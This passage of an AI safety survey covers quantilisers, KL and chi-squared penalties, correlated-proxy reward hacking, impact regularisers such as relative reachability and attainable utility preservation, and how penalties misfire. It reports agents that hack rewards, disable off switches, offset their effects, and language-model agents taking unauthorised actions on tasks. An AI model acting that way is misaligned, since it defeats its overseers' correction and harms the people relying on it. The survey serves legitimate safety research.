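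A quantiliser uses only the ranking of actions, so overestimating an action that is already at the top changes nothing. Under a KL penalty, the action's probability grows exponentially with the overestimate until it has most of the probability. In the disk-space example with β = 1, the KL-penalised policy wipes the disk 34% of the time, compared with 10% for the 0.1-quantiliser. Its hidden cost is nearly twice the quantiliser's, even though its KL divergence is lower.

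### Heavy-tailed errors

How much this matters depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if U is heavy-tailed under γ, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average U and a KL divergence from γ arbitrarily close to zero. Much as in the one-in-a-billion example, the policy gives a total probability of c/t to outputs that score above some threshold t, so its average score is at least about c. As t rises with c fixed, the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

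Such a policy can achieve a huge score with no more true value than γ, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty instead raises true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a version of this result for an agent that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold. This agent is a quantiliser whose q is the probability that an output drawn from γ passes the threshold. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, the average true value returns to γ's as the threshold rises and q shrinks, because nearly every output that passes does so through error. If the tails are light enough, the average true value can keep rising. The ceiling on hidden cost holds at any fixed q, but a very small q is useful only if the errors are light-tailed.

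They then looked at two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. On 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model, Starling's scores seemed roughly normally distributed, as did Pythia's on random strings of tokens. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring strings also found nothing dangerous. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

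This is mildly reassuring about these two small reward models, but a light-tailed score is only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. The assumption that errors are independent of true value is a bigger problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that optimising a small reward model eventually lowers the score from a better one, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the errors depend on true value. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of true value but vary only among mediocre outputs. Strong selection for a high score then favours mediocre outputs. They conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

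### Chi-squared penalties and correlated proxies

Chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the average density ratio over the actions a policy takes, minus 1. It uses the ratio itself, whereas KL divergence uses the logarithm, so very large ratios count for far more. A 0.1-quantiliser has a χ² of at most 9. In the one-in-a-billion example, a χ² limit of 9 would let a policy take the harmful action about one time in 10,500, for an expected cost of about 9,500, compared with 13 million under the KL limit and 1 under the density-ratio limit.

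Limiting the density ratio caps the expected hidden cost whenever the average hidden cost under γ is finite. A χ² limit caps it if the variance under γ is also finite, and a KL limit requires the distribution of hidden costs under γ to have light tails.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call U a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with true value across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less true value than the reference policy. They prove a lower bound on the optimised policy's improvement in true value in terms of r, the gain in U and χ².

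A later paper tightens this result. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case across every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Measured in standard deviations, the improvement in true value is at least

r·x − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − x²),

where x is the policy's gain in average proxy score. The first term is the part of true value that moves with the proxy. The second covers the part unrelated to the proxy, which in the worst case is lowest wherever the policy has added the most probability.

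For a given policy, both papers' limits are positive under the same condition, x > √((1 − r²)χ²), which is hard to meet. If proxy scores are normally distributed, a 0.1-quantiliser gains 1.75 standard deviations of proxy score with a χ² of 9, so improvement is guaranteed only if r is above 0.81. A 0.5-quantiliser needs an r above 0.60.

Unlike the quantiliser's original guarantee, this guarantee allows for hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. However, designers must know r, and rare disasters can make it misleading. In the disk-space example, the correlation between U and true value under γ is −0.22, so U does not count as a proxy. Designers whose records contained no cases of plan E or F would estimate the correlation at about 0.45.

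Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments. In RLHF they used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength they tried (higher is better).

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions visited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
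| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The penalties in the last two columns differ in two ways. One uses KL divergence to compare what the policies do in each state, while the other uses χ² divergence and also compares which states they reach. (In RLHF, comparing states makes no difference because the model gives a single response.) In insulin dosing, giving slightly too little insulin at each step is a small change in each action but eventually takes glucose far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on states and actions visited scored −48.9 there, so most of the improvement came from comparing states and little from χ². In the tomato game, χ² made more of the difference. In RLHF, its lead over KL was 0.13, smaller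 than the variation between the KL runs.

These results show that a penalty can prevent severe reward hacking, but they use the best strength for each method, which designers who cannot see true reward would have to guess. Liu and colleagues report that their method beats Laidlaw and colleagues' on worst-case reward in five environments, which is unsurprising because their method optimises it. Their finding that average reward was also higher and less variable across a wide range of correlations is more useful.

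### When the reference model is an imitation

All these methods measure distance from γ, but γ is usually a model of the people the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the model while being far from the people. If a person never takes some action but the model gives it a tiny probability, a policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model and infinite KL divergence from the person.

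Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and favours those with short programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis that fits the data, and some simple event that has never yet happened.
2. Write a second hypothesis that makes identical predictions until the event happens and then predicts behaviour that nearly maximises U.
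3. This takes only a little extra program, say Δ bits, so the imitator gives the second hypothesis at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. The data cannot separate them, because the event has not happened.
4. Once the event happens, a policy that nearly maximises U therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits.

This argument holds even if the person would never behave that way, because the imitator has no grounds to rule it out. More data helps extremely slowly, because it only slightly increases the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened.

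A density-ratio limit works better than a KL limit here. Suppose Δ is 20 bits, so the imitator gives the harmful behaviour a probability of about one in a million. A 0.1-quantiliser choosing a whole course of behaviour would then pick it at most once in 100,000 times, whereas a KL limit of 2.30 nats would allow it about one time in five. But the quantiliser's ceiling is still a multiple of the imitator's expected harm, which may be much higher than the person's. A limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, would be worse. If it were loose enough to permit a 0.1-quantiliser, it would also permit a one-in-a-billion action 90% of the time.

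Because real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open language model. They report that Mixtral seldom gave simple behaviours very low probability and that the agent exploited this, with bad but not catastrophic results. This supports the argument's claim that imitators are too permissive, but it does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in the relevant sense. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they could not test it because its exact form takes too much computation to run.

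### When limited optimisation helps

Two papers from 2026 examine how far an agent can safely optimise a flawed proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed proxy for the outcomes its designers want. The paper compares this agent with an uninformed policy, such as an untrained network controlling a robot that mostly falls over. Such a policy is useless but too incompetent to do much damage. The paper defines an outcome as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold, which lies between the value the uninformed policy achieves and the value a capable agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary goal.

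Their first theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. This minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, because the proxy must also identify alternatives in case the agent cannot reach the first safe outcome.

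The minimum depends heavily on the inputs. If the safety threshold is 0.5, maximising an arbitrary goal is worth about 0.01, and a capable agent could bring about any given outcome one time in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by supposing that one safe outcome takes terabytes to describe and that the proxy must cover millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version relaxes this assumption, but only for groups of outcomes with exactly the same value.

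The "Goldilocks' Law" covers limited optimisation, in which the agent starts from the best uninformed policies and maximises the proxy under a KL penalty. For any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy containing at most that much information lets the agent beat every uninformed policy on average, given the right amount of optimisation pressure. This requires only that some of the starting policies are sometimes truly better than others.

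The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent random noise. Because the noise is independent of the true reward, a slight shift towards higher scores improves true reward on average. This shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not whether a given proxy is suitable, how much optimisation is safe, or how large the gain will be.

If γ, U and true value are known, the effect of a little optimisation is easy to calculate. As the KL penalty is first relaxed from pure imitation of γ, true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between U and true value under γ. A little optimisation therefore helps exactly when Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation is positive. In the disk-space example the covariance is −7.9, so even slight KL-penalised optimisation does harm.

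Wahi's exact calculations show both possibilities in a system with five outputs.

| Output | Probability under γ | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Sampling from γ gives an average true reward of 0.3085. Proxy A, whose correlation with true reward is 0.93, is accurate for the common outputs but overrates two rare ones. Under best-of-n, true reward rises to 0.680 at n = 8, falls below its starting value by n = 100 and ends near 0.1, when the system almost always returns output e. As the KL penalty weakens, true reward peaks at about 0.666, then drops to 0.398 at the weakest penalty Wahi tried.

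Proxy B has its largest error on the most common output and a correlation of −0.43 with true reward. True reward falls from the start under both methods, and best-of-2 already cuts it to 0.18. Staying close to γ gives little protection here, because γ produces the bad output half the time.

A quantiliser does better than either method on proxy A. With q = 0.2 it averages 0.79, because it keeps c, d and e in their proportions under γ, and c is by far the most common of the three. On proxy B, no value of q raises true reward above 0.31.

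The calculations show that the size of a policy's shift is a poor guide to the damage, though they don't show how often real reward models resemble A or B. Wahi gives another example, in which the proxy overstates the true reward of a policy with a KL divergence of 0.013 more than that of a policy with a divergence of 0.28, because the smaller shift is directly towards the proxy's error.

### Quantilisers at scale

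No one appears to have published results from training a quantiliser at the scale of a modern language model. Carey's networks learned from at most a few thousand recordings of simple games.

Running a quantiliser on a language model requires no training, however, because the sampling method from the previous section works there too. Suppose a developer draws 100 outputs and returns one of the top 10 at random. An output a appears on average 100 × γ(a) times among the draws, and each copy has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, so the probability of returning a is at most 10 × γ(a). The density ratio is therefore at most 10, and the cost bound holds exactly, even with a finite sample. The drawback is that every answer requires generating 100 outputs.

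Training a second model to imitate the selected outputs would avoid that computation but lose the guarantee. Ordinary imitation training penalises a model for giving too little probability to the selected outputs, but barely penalises it for giving a little probability to outputs that γ almost never produces. Since a language model assigns a probability to any output, the developer could calculate each output's density ratio and withhold any output whose ratio exceeds 10. This would restore the guarantee if withholding an answer does no harm.

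## Impact regularisation: charging for changes to the world

An impact regulariser needs no base distribution. It takes the option with the highest

score = U − λI,

where I is the option's measured impact and the weight λ is the amount of proxy utility that one unit of impact costs. At λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary maximiser. The larger λ is, the less impact it will accept for the sake of a higher U.

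The formula puts a ceiling on measured impact. Suppose that doing nothing has a U of zero and an impact of zero. The agent then takes another option only if U − λI is at least zero, which means that

I ≤ U/λ.

If U cannot exceed 10 and λ is 2, the agent never takes an option with a measured impact above 5, however well it searches. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) recommends a bounded U because an agent with an unbounded one could accept a huge penalty in exchange for a huge score.

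Unlike a quantiliser's guarantee, this one limits only the impact the designers chose to measure, not the hidden cost. To limit hidden cost too, they need to know a number κ such that no option's hidden cost exceeds κ times its impact. The hidden cost is then at most κU/λ. In the disk-space example, κ must be at least 100/10 = 10 to cover plan E, which wipes the disk. No κ is large enough to cover plan F, which overwrites another team's files, because its measured impact is zero.

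Penalising irreversible changes, rather than forbidding them, lets an agent make the ones that are worthwhile. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent forbidden to make irreversible changes could never make an omelette, because it could not break the eggs. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

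### Early proposals

Every action changes the world slightly and permanently, even if it only shifts some particles, so designers have to decide which changes count. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) suggest describing the world with millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI taking over the world would disturb many of these measurements at once.

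Their impact measure compares two forecasts of those measurements, one for a world in which somebody switched the AI on and one for a world in which it stayed off. To make the second world a real possibility, the signal that switches the AI on could pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Impact is the largest difference between the forecasts in the probability of any combination of measurements. They use forecasts because trivial actions can have large effects that nobody could predict. If the AI served a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this happened to decide a very close election, they would still want to call that low impact.

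Another of their measures is how much turning the AI on changes the expected value of any utility function in a large set. Attainable utility preservation, one of the two main measures used since, is based on a similar idea.

Amodei and colleagues discussed this idea in 2016 as an "impact regularizer". They warned that the penalty may depend heavily on how designers describe the world. For example, a spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it includes only that the fan is on. One remedy they suggested is to learn the penalty from many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

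"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses penalising the agent's influence over the world, using a measure called empowerment. But empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its future, not how large its effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it.

### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues divide an impact penalty into two design choices: the baseline, which is the state of the world that the agent's effects are measured against, and the measure of deviation from it. The choice of baseline matters even for a household robot taking out the kitchen rubbish while somebody eats dinner.

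With a **starting-state baseline**, the robot compares the kitchen with how it was at the start, when the bin was full and the dinner was on the plate. This baseline is easy to specify, but it penalises the robot for every change since then, whoever caused it. The robot therefore has a reason to take the plate away before the diner can finish, a fault known as interference.

With an **inaction baseline**, the robot compares the kitchen with how it would be now if the robot had stood still all evening. The diner would have eaten anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for the empty plate. It does get a penalty for the empty bin, and this continues for as long as the bin would otherwise have been full. After collecting its reward, the robot may bring the rubbish back to stop the penalty, which is known as offsetting.

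With a **stepwise inaction baseline**, the robot compares each action with standing still for that one step. It incurs the penalty for carrying the bag out when it does so, and afterwards the empty bin is part of the baseline, so bringing the rubbish back would not reduce that penalty.

The last two baselines depend on what "doing nothing" means. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely just stop. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee while it drives. Designers could define inaction as continuing to follow the road, but it is hard to find a definition that works for every task.

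### Relative reachability

A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. But a single irreversible change incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase can break another ninety-nine without further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability avoids this by counting how many other states the agent has made harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. If the agent can get from x to y in N steps, R(x; y) is δᴺ, where δ is a discount factor of at most 1. (If the number of steps is uncertain, R is the expected value under the best policy.) With δ = 1, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there. The penalty for being in state s when the baseline state is s′ is

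I(s) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is the number of states. Taking the maximum with zero means that the agent pays for states it has made harder to reach but gets no credit for states it has made easier to reach.

For example, a robot starts at the top left of a grid with two rows of three cells and has to reach the top right, with a vase in the cell between. It can take two steps along the top row and break the vase, or go around it through the bottom row in four steps.

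A state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. Five states have a whole vase, since the robot cannot enter the cell of an unbroken vase, and six have a broken one. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 11 states, because it can still break the vase. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only the six states with a broken vase. With δ = 1 and the stepwise baseline, breaking the vase therefore has an impact of 5/11, or about 0.45, and every step of the detour has an impact of zero.

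If the robot earns 10 for arriving and loses 1 per step, the short route scores 8 − 0.45λ and the detour scores 6. The robot takes the detour when λ is above about 4.4.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers can correct a goal after seeing it go wrong, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed something the correct goal requires. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has written that goal down. Their proposal relies on different goals sharing needs. Spilt paint on a factory floor, for instance, hinders every goal that needs the floor clean.

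In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers supply a set of n auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. Let Vᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could go on to collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

I(s, a) = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s, ∅)|.

This is the average change in what the agent could achieve, measured against the stepwise inaction baseline. The 2019 paper divides the total change by Σ Vᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability if it does nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary goals do not matter.

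To illustrate the calculation, suppose there are two auxiliary goals in the same grid: being in the bottom-right cell, and being in the top-left cell with the vase whole. Each goal is worth 1, multiplied by 0.9 for every step the robot still needs to reach it.

| First move | Value of bottom-right goal | Value of top-left goal | AUP penalty | Relative reachability penalty (δ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
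| Stay | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Right, breaking the vase | 0.81 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

AUP gives moving down a small penalty because the move changes how quickly the robot can achieve each goal. Discounted relative reachability would also penalise reversible moves.

AUP generalises relative reachability. The two are equivalent when AUP has one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and counts only losses of ability. The equivalence also requires that the agent can collect each reward only once per episode. With other auxiliary goals, AUP can cover abilities that a list of reachable states does not capture well.

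AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an agent whose designers are about to switch it off. Disabling the off switch would let the agent achieve far more than it could while off. A penalty on losses alone would not deter this, but AUP penalises the gain heavily. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also gives the agent more reason to avoid welcome changes.

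*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later formalised the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent its true objective only after a delay. The agent's best strategy is to maximise its expected performance over the objectives it might be given. This supports the general aim of keeping options open, but the designers must still decide which objectives are plausible.

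### Tests in gridworlds

The first experiments used gridworlds, tiny games in which an agent moves between cells. Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with three measures of deviation: relative reachability, attainable utility and simple unreachability of the baseline state. They scored each agent from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

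| Gridworld | Desired behaviour | Score with no penalty | Penalties that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi | Reach the goal without taking a diner's dish off a conveyor belt | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase | Take a vase off a conveyor belt and leave it off | 0.98 | Most penalties with the inaction baseline |
| Box | Reach the goal without pushing a box into a corner | 0 | Unreachability, with every baseline |

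Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three games when combined with the stepwise baseline. However, an agent with no penalty also did well in the sushi and vase games, so those games test whether a penalty creates a new problem. Only the box game tests whether the penalty prevents damage that the agent would otherwise do. The agents also had a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if they did nothing.

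Turner and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. In four of their five gridworlds, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding one side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and leave it off the belt. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task. Its evaluators deducted 2 points for the side effect, but the agent did not know about this penalty.

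Each of AUP's 30 auxiliary goals assigned every state a random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so none of them described the side effects.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Pallet | Vase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
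| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| AUP counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model of the game | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |

The most surprising result is that random goals were enough, with as few as five sufficing in the crate game. If an agent's ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to its ability to pursue another, the designers would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate.

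The results are weaker evidence that AUP is better than relative reachability. Relative reachability was tested with the inaction baseline and a penalty only on losses, and AUP variants with those features failed the same two games between them. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five games with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains as well. AUP's practical advantage is that it needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, whereas relative reachability needs a figure for every pair of states, which is a billion billion figures in a game with a billion states.

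### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife, from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves around the grid creating and destroying cells, and a small disturbance can spread a long way. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) notes that existing impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in such large, changing environments.

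Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to SafeLife. Rewards drawn at random for each state would have been too hard to learn there, so they made a single auxiliary goal automatically:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, recording what it saw.
2. A neural network learned to compress each observation into one number, which became the auxiliary reward.
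3. For a million steps, a second network learned how much of that reward the agent could obtain after each action.
4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, with λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1.

Green cells had no effect on the task reward. The side-effect score was the distance between their final arrangement and the one that would have developed without the agent. The comparison agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no penalty.

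| Task | AUP's reward relative to PPO | AUP's side effects relative to PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build grey patterns | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks and lost reward in only one. The size of the reduction is less certain. In a later set of runs on the first task, the same settings kept 98% of PPO's reward but caused just over half of its side effects, up from 28% in the earlier runs. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on. When every training episode used a new level, side effects tended to be higher, though some versions of AUP still reduced them substantially without losing reward.

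A much cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, did better than AUP on side effects in two of the tasks, but the agent always earned less reward with it than with AUP. Those tasks suited the cruder penalty because little changed in them unless the agent changed it. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. These results are the study's clearest evidence that the choice of baseline and measure matters outside tiny gridworlds.

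The reason a single auxiliary goal was enough is unclear. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any single goal can be used to detect the destruction. But four or eight goals gave worse results than one, whereas more goals had helped in the gridworlds. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, which would explain why the agent sometimes earned more reward than PPO.

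### Side effects of language-model agents

These experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used small agents in games. Developers now give language models access to email, calendars and other tools, which makes side effects a practical problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the agent's actions are checked automatically to determine whether the agent did the job and whether it did anything it had no authority to do, such as contacting the wrong person.

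Eleven leading language models attempted every task, for a total of 2,211 runs. They took unauthorised actions in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, which an evaluation of success alone would have missed. Violations were most common when requests were ambiguous, at a rate of 38.8%, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds of trap. The rate was also about twice as high for tasks with several tools or interdependent items as for tasks with independent items.

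These figures measure how often agents cause side effects, not whether an impact penalty would prevent them. A penalty seems most promising for overreach, where the agent changes more than the user asked for. It would probably help less with ambiguous requests. Emailing the wrong Alice changes the world about as much as emailing the right one, so the two actions could have nearly the same measured impact. It would be better for the agent to ask the user which Alice they meant.

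### Choosing the weight

Krakovna and colleagues chose λ for their gridworld games by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each game and keeping the one with the best true performance. Designers of a real system usually cannot measure true performance. They also cannot simply copy a value from another system, because the right λ depends on the units of U and I. If they double every value of U, they must also double λ to get the same behaviour.

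Turner and colleagues' scaled version of AUP gives λ a more consistent meaning. In most of their gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent loses all its ability to pursue auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. In the crate game, lowering λ too far brought the side effects back.

A cautious way to set λ for a new system is to start with a value so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein describe this method but doubt that it is safe. The designers might lower λ a million times with no effect, and the next reduction could change the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no useful behaviour in between.

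The six plans show how this could happen. Suppose for now that the impact measure also covers the other team's server and gives plan F an impact of 10. The agent's choice then depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Plan chosen | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 6 | A: do nothing | 0 |
| 0.44 to 6 | C: compress old logs | 6 |
| Below 0.44 | E: wipe the disk | −90 |

Compressing the logs beats doing nothing when λ is below 6, the plan's score divided by its impact. Wiping the disk beats compressing the logs when λ is below (10 − 6)/(10 − 1), or 0.44, the extra score divided by the extra impact. Deleting the backups would be a milder failure, but it is not the best choice at any λ, so someone lowering λ would get no warning before wiping the disk became the best plan.

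Designers can get that warning by instead having the agent maximise U while keeping I below a limit. As they raise the limit, the agent first compresses the logs, then deletes the backups at a limit of 6, and wipes the disk only at 10.

Whether a safe range of λ exists depends on the impact measure. If wiping the disk had an impact of only 1.6, the agent would switch directly from doing nothing to wiping the disk as λ fell below 6.25. The range is wide when dangerous plans have much more impact than useful ones. For example, if one useful plan earns 30% of the maximum score and every dangerous plan has at least ten times its impact, the top of the safe range is at least 3.8 times the bottom.

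This suggests lowering λ by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. Repeated halving cannot skip a range whose top is more than twice its bottom, wherever that range lies. The designers can choose the starting value from the ceiling on impact, I ≤ U/λ. If a trivial job has a measured impact of 0.1 and U cannot exceed 10, then at λ = 100 the agent can have no more impact than the trivial job. In the disk-space example, five halvings bring λ to about 3.1, and the agent compresses the logs. The designers must then recognise that this is good enough and stop.

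Training may require the opposite order. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues started λ low and raised it, because an agent that faces a strong penalty before it has learned the task may learn only to stand still. When they raised the final λ well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. Starting with a weak penalty is acceptable in a simulator, where the agent can do no real damage, but in the real world it would defeat the purpose of the procedure.

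Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that there may be no safe range for a powerful AI. People might report and discuss anything it did, which could affect economic policy or the development of AI, so every useful action might count as high impact. They suggest exempting chosen effects from the penalty, such as the content of a message the AI sends. The penalty then discourages the AI from influencing the world in other ways, but doesn't make the message safe.

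Lowering λ gradually also does not prevent changes that the measure leaves out. If plan F's measured impact is zero again, as it was originally, the agent chooses that plan at every λ above 0.1, including the supposedly safe starting value of 100, and overwrites the other team's files on its first run.

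## How impact penalties misfire or are evaded

Plan F escapes the penalty because the impact measure covers only one server. Even when the measure covers everything it should, a penalty can misfire if the baseline or the measure of deviation rewards unwanted behaviour. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace such problems to the choice of baseline, measure of deviation and weight λ. Researchers have since made some progress on the weight, but most of the other problems are still open.

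### Offsetting

Offsetting means undoing an earlier effect to stop a penalty, as the kitchen robot does when it brings the rubbish back. In Krakovna and colleagues' vase game, the same inaction baseline can make an agent undo a rescue. The agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalised for the unbroken vase at every remaining step unless it puts the vase back on the belt.

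A more capable agent could offset its effects on a much larger scale. Arbital's article *Low impact* describes a hypothetical agent that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The agent cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths unchanged.

One way to prevent offsetting is to penalise only irreversible losses. Krakovna and colleagues found that undiscounted relative reachability did not cause offsetting, even with the inaction baseline. The agent could always put the vase back on the conveyor belt, so it received no penalty for taking it off and had nothing to offset. But the agent also receives no penalty for any other reversible change, however long it would take to reverse.

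The usual fix is the stepwise inaction baseline, which penalises each action once, when the agent takes it. In its simplest form, this misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the baseline already includes the falling vase by the time it lands, so the penalty misses the breakage. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. They compare a rollout that starts after the action with one that starts after a step of doing nothing, and the difference includes the broken vase.

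Rollouts also cause a problem because they assume that the agent stops acting after each step. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps would be penalised as though it could not prepare to land. They suggest using the agent's current policy to predict what it would do next.

The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for offsetting that people want. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika [Victoria Krakovna], 2020) gives a more serious example. An agent is driving along a straight road, and the car keeps moving if the agent does nothing. When a pedestrian crosses at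 a red light ahead, the baseline already includes the collision. The penalty then gives the agent no reason to brake, and may even be higher if it does.

Stuart Armstrong added in the comments that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. The agent measures impact from a new starting point at each step, so it can disagree with its later self about which effects count. It might then give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later.

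Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline but giving the reward only while the task stays done. In the vase game, the agent would then lose its reward if it put the vase back on the belt, and in the shopping example it would still have a reason to close the door. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. Many tasks have no single finished state. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

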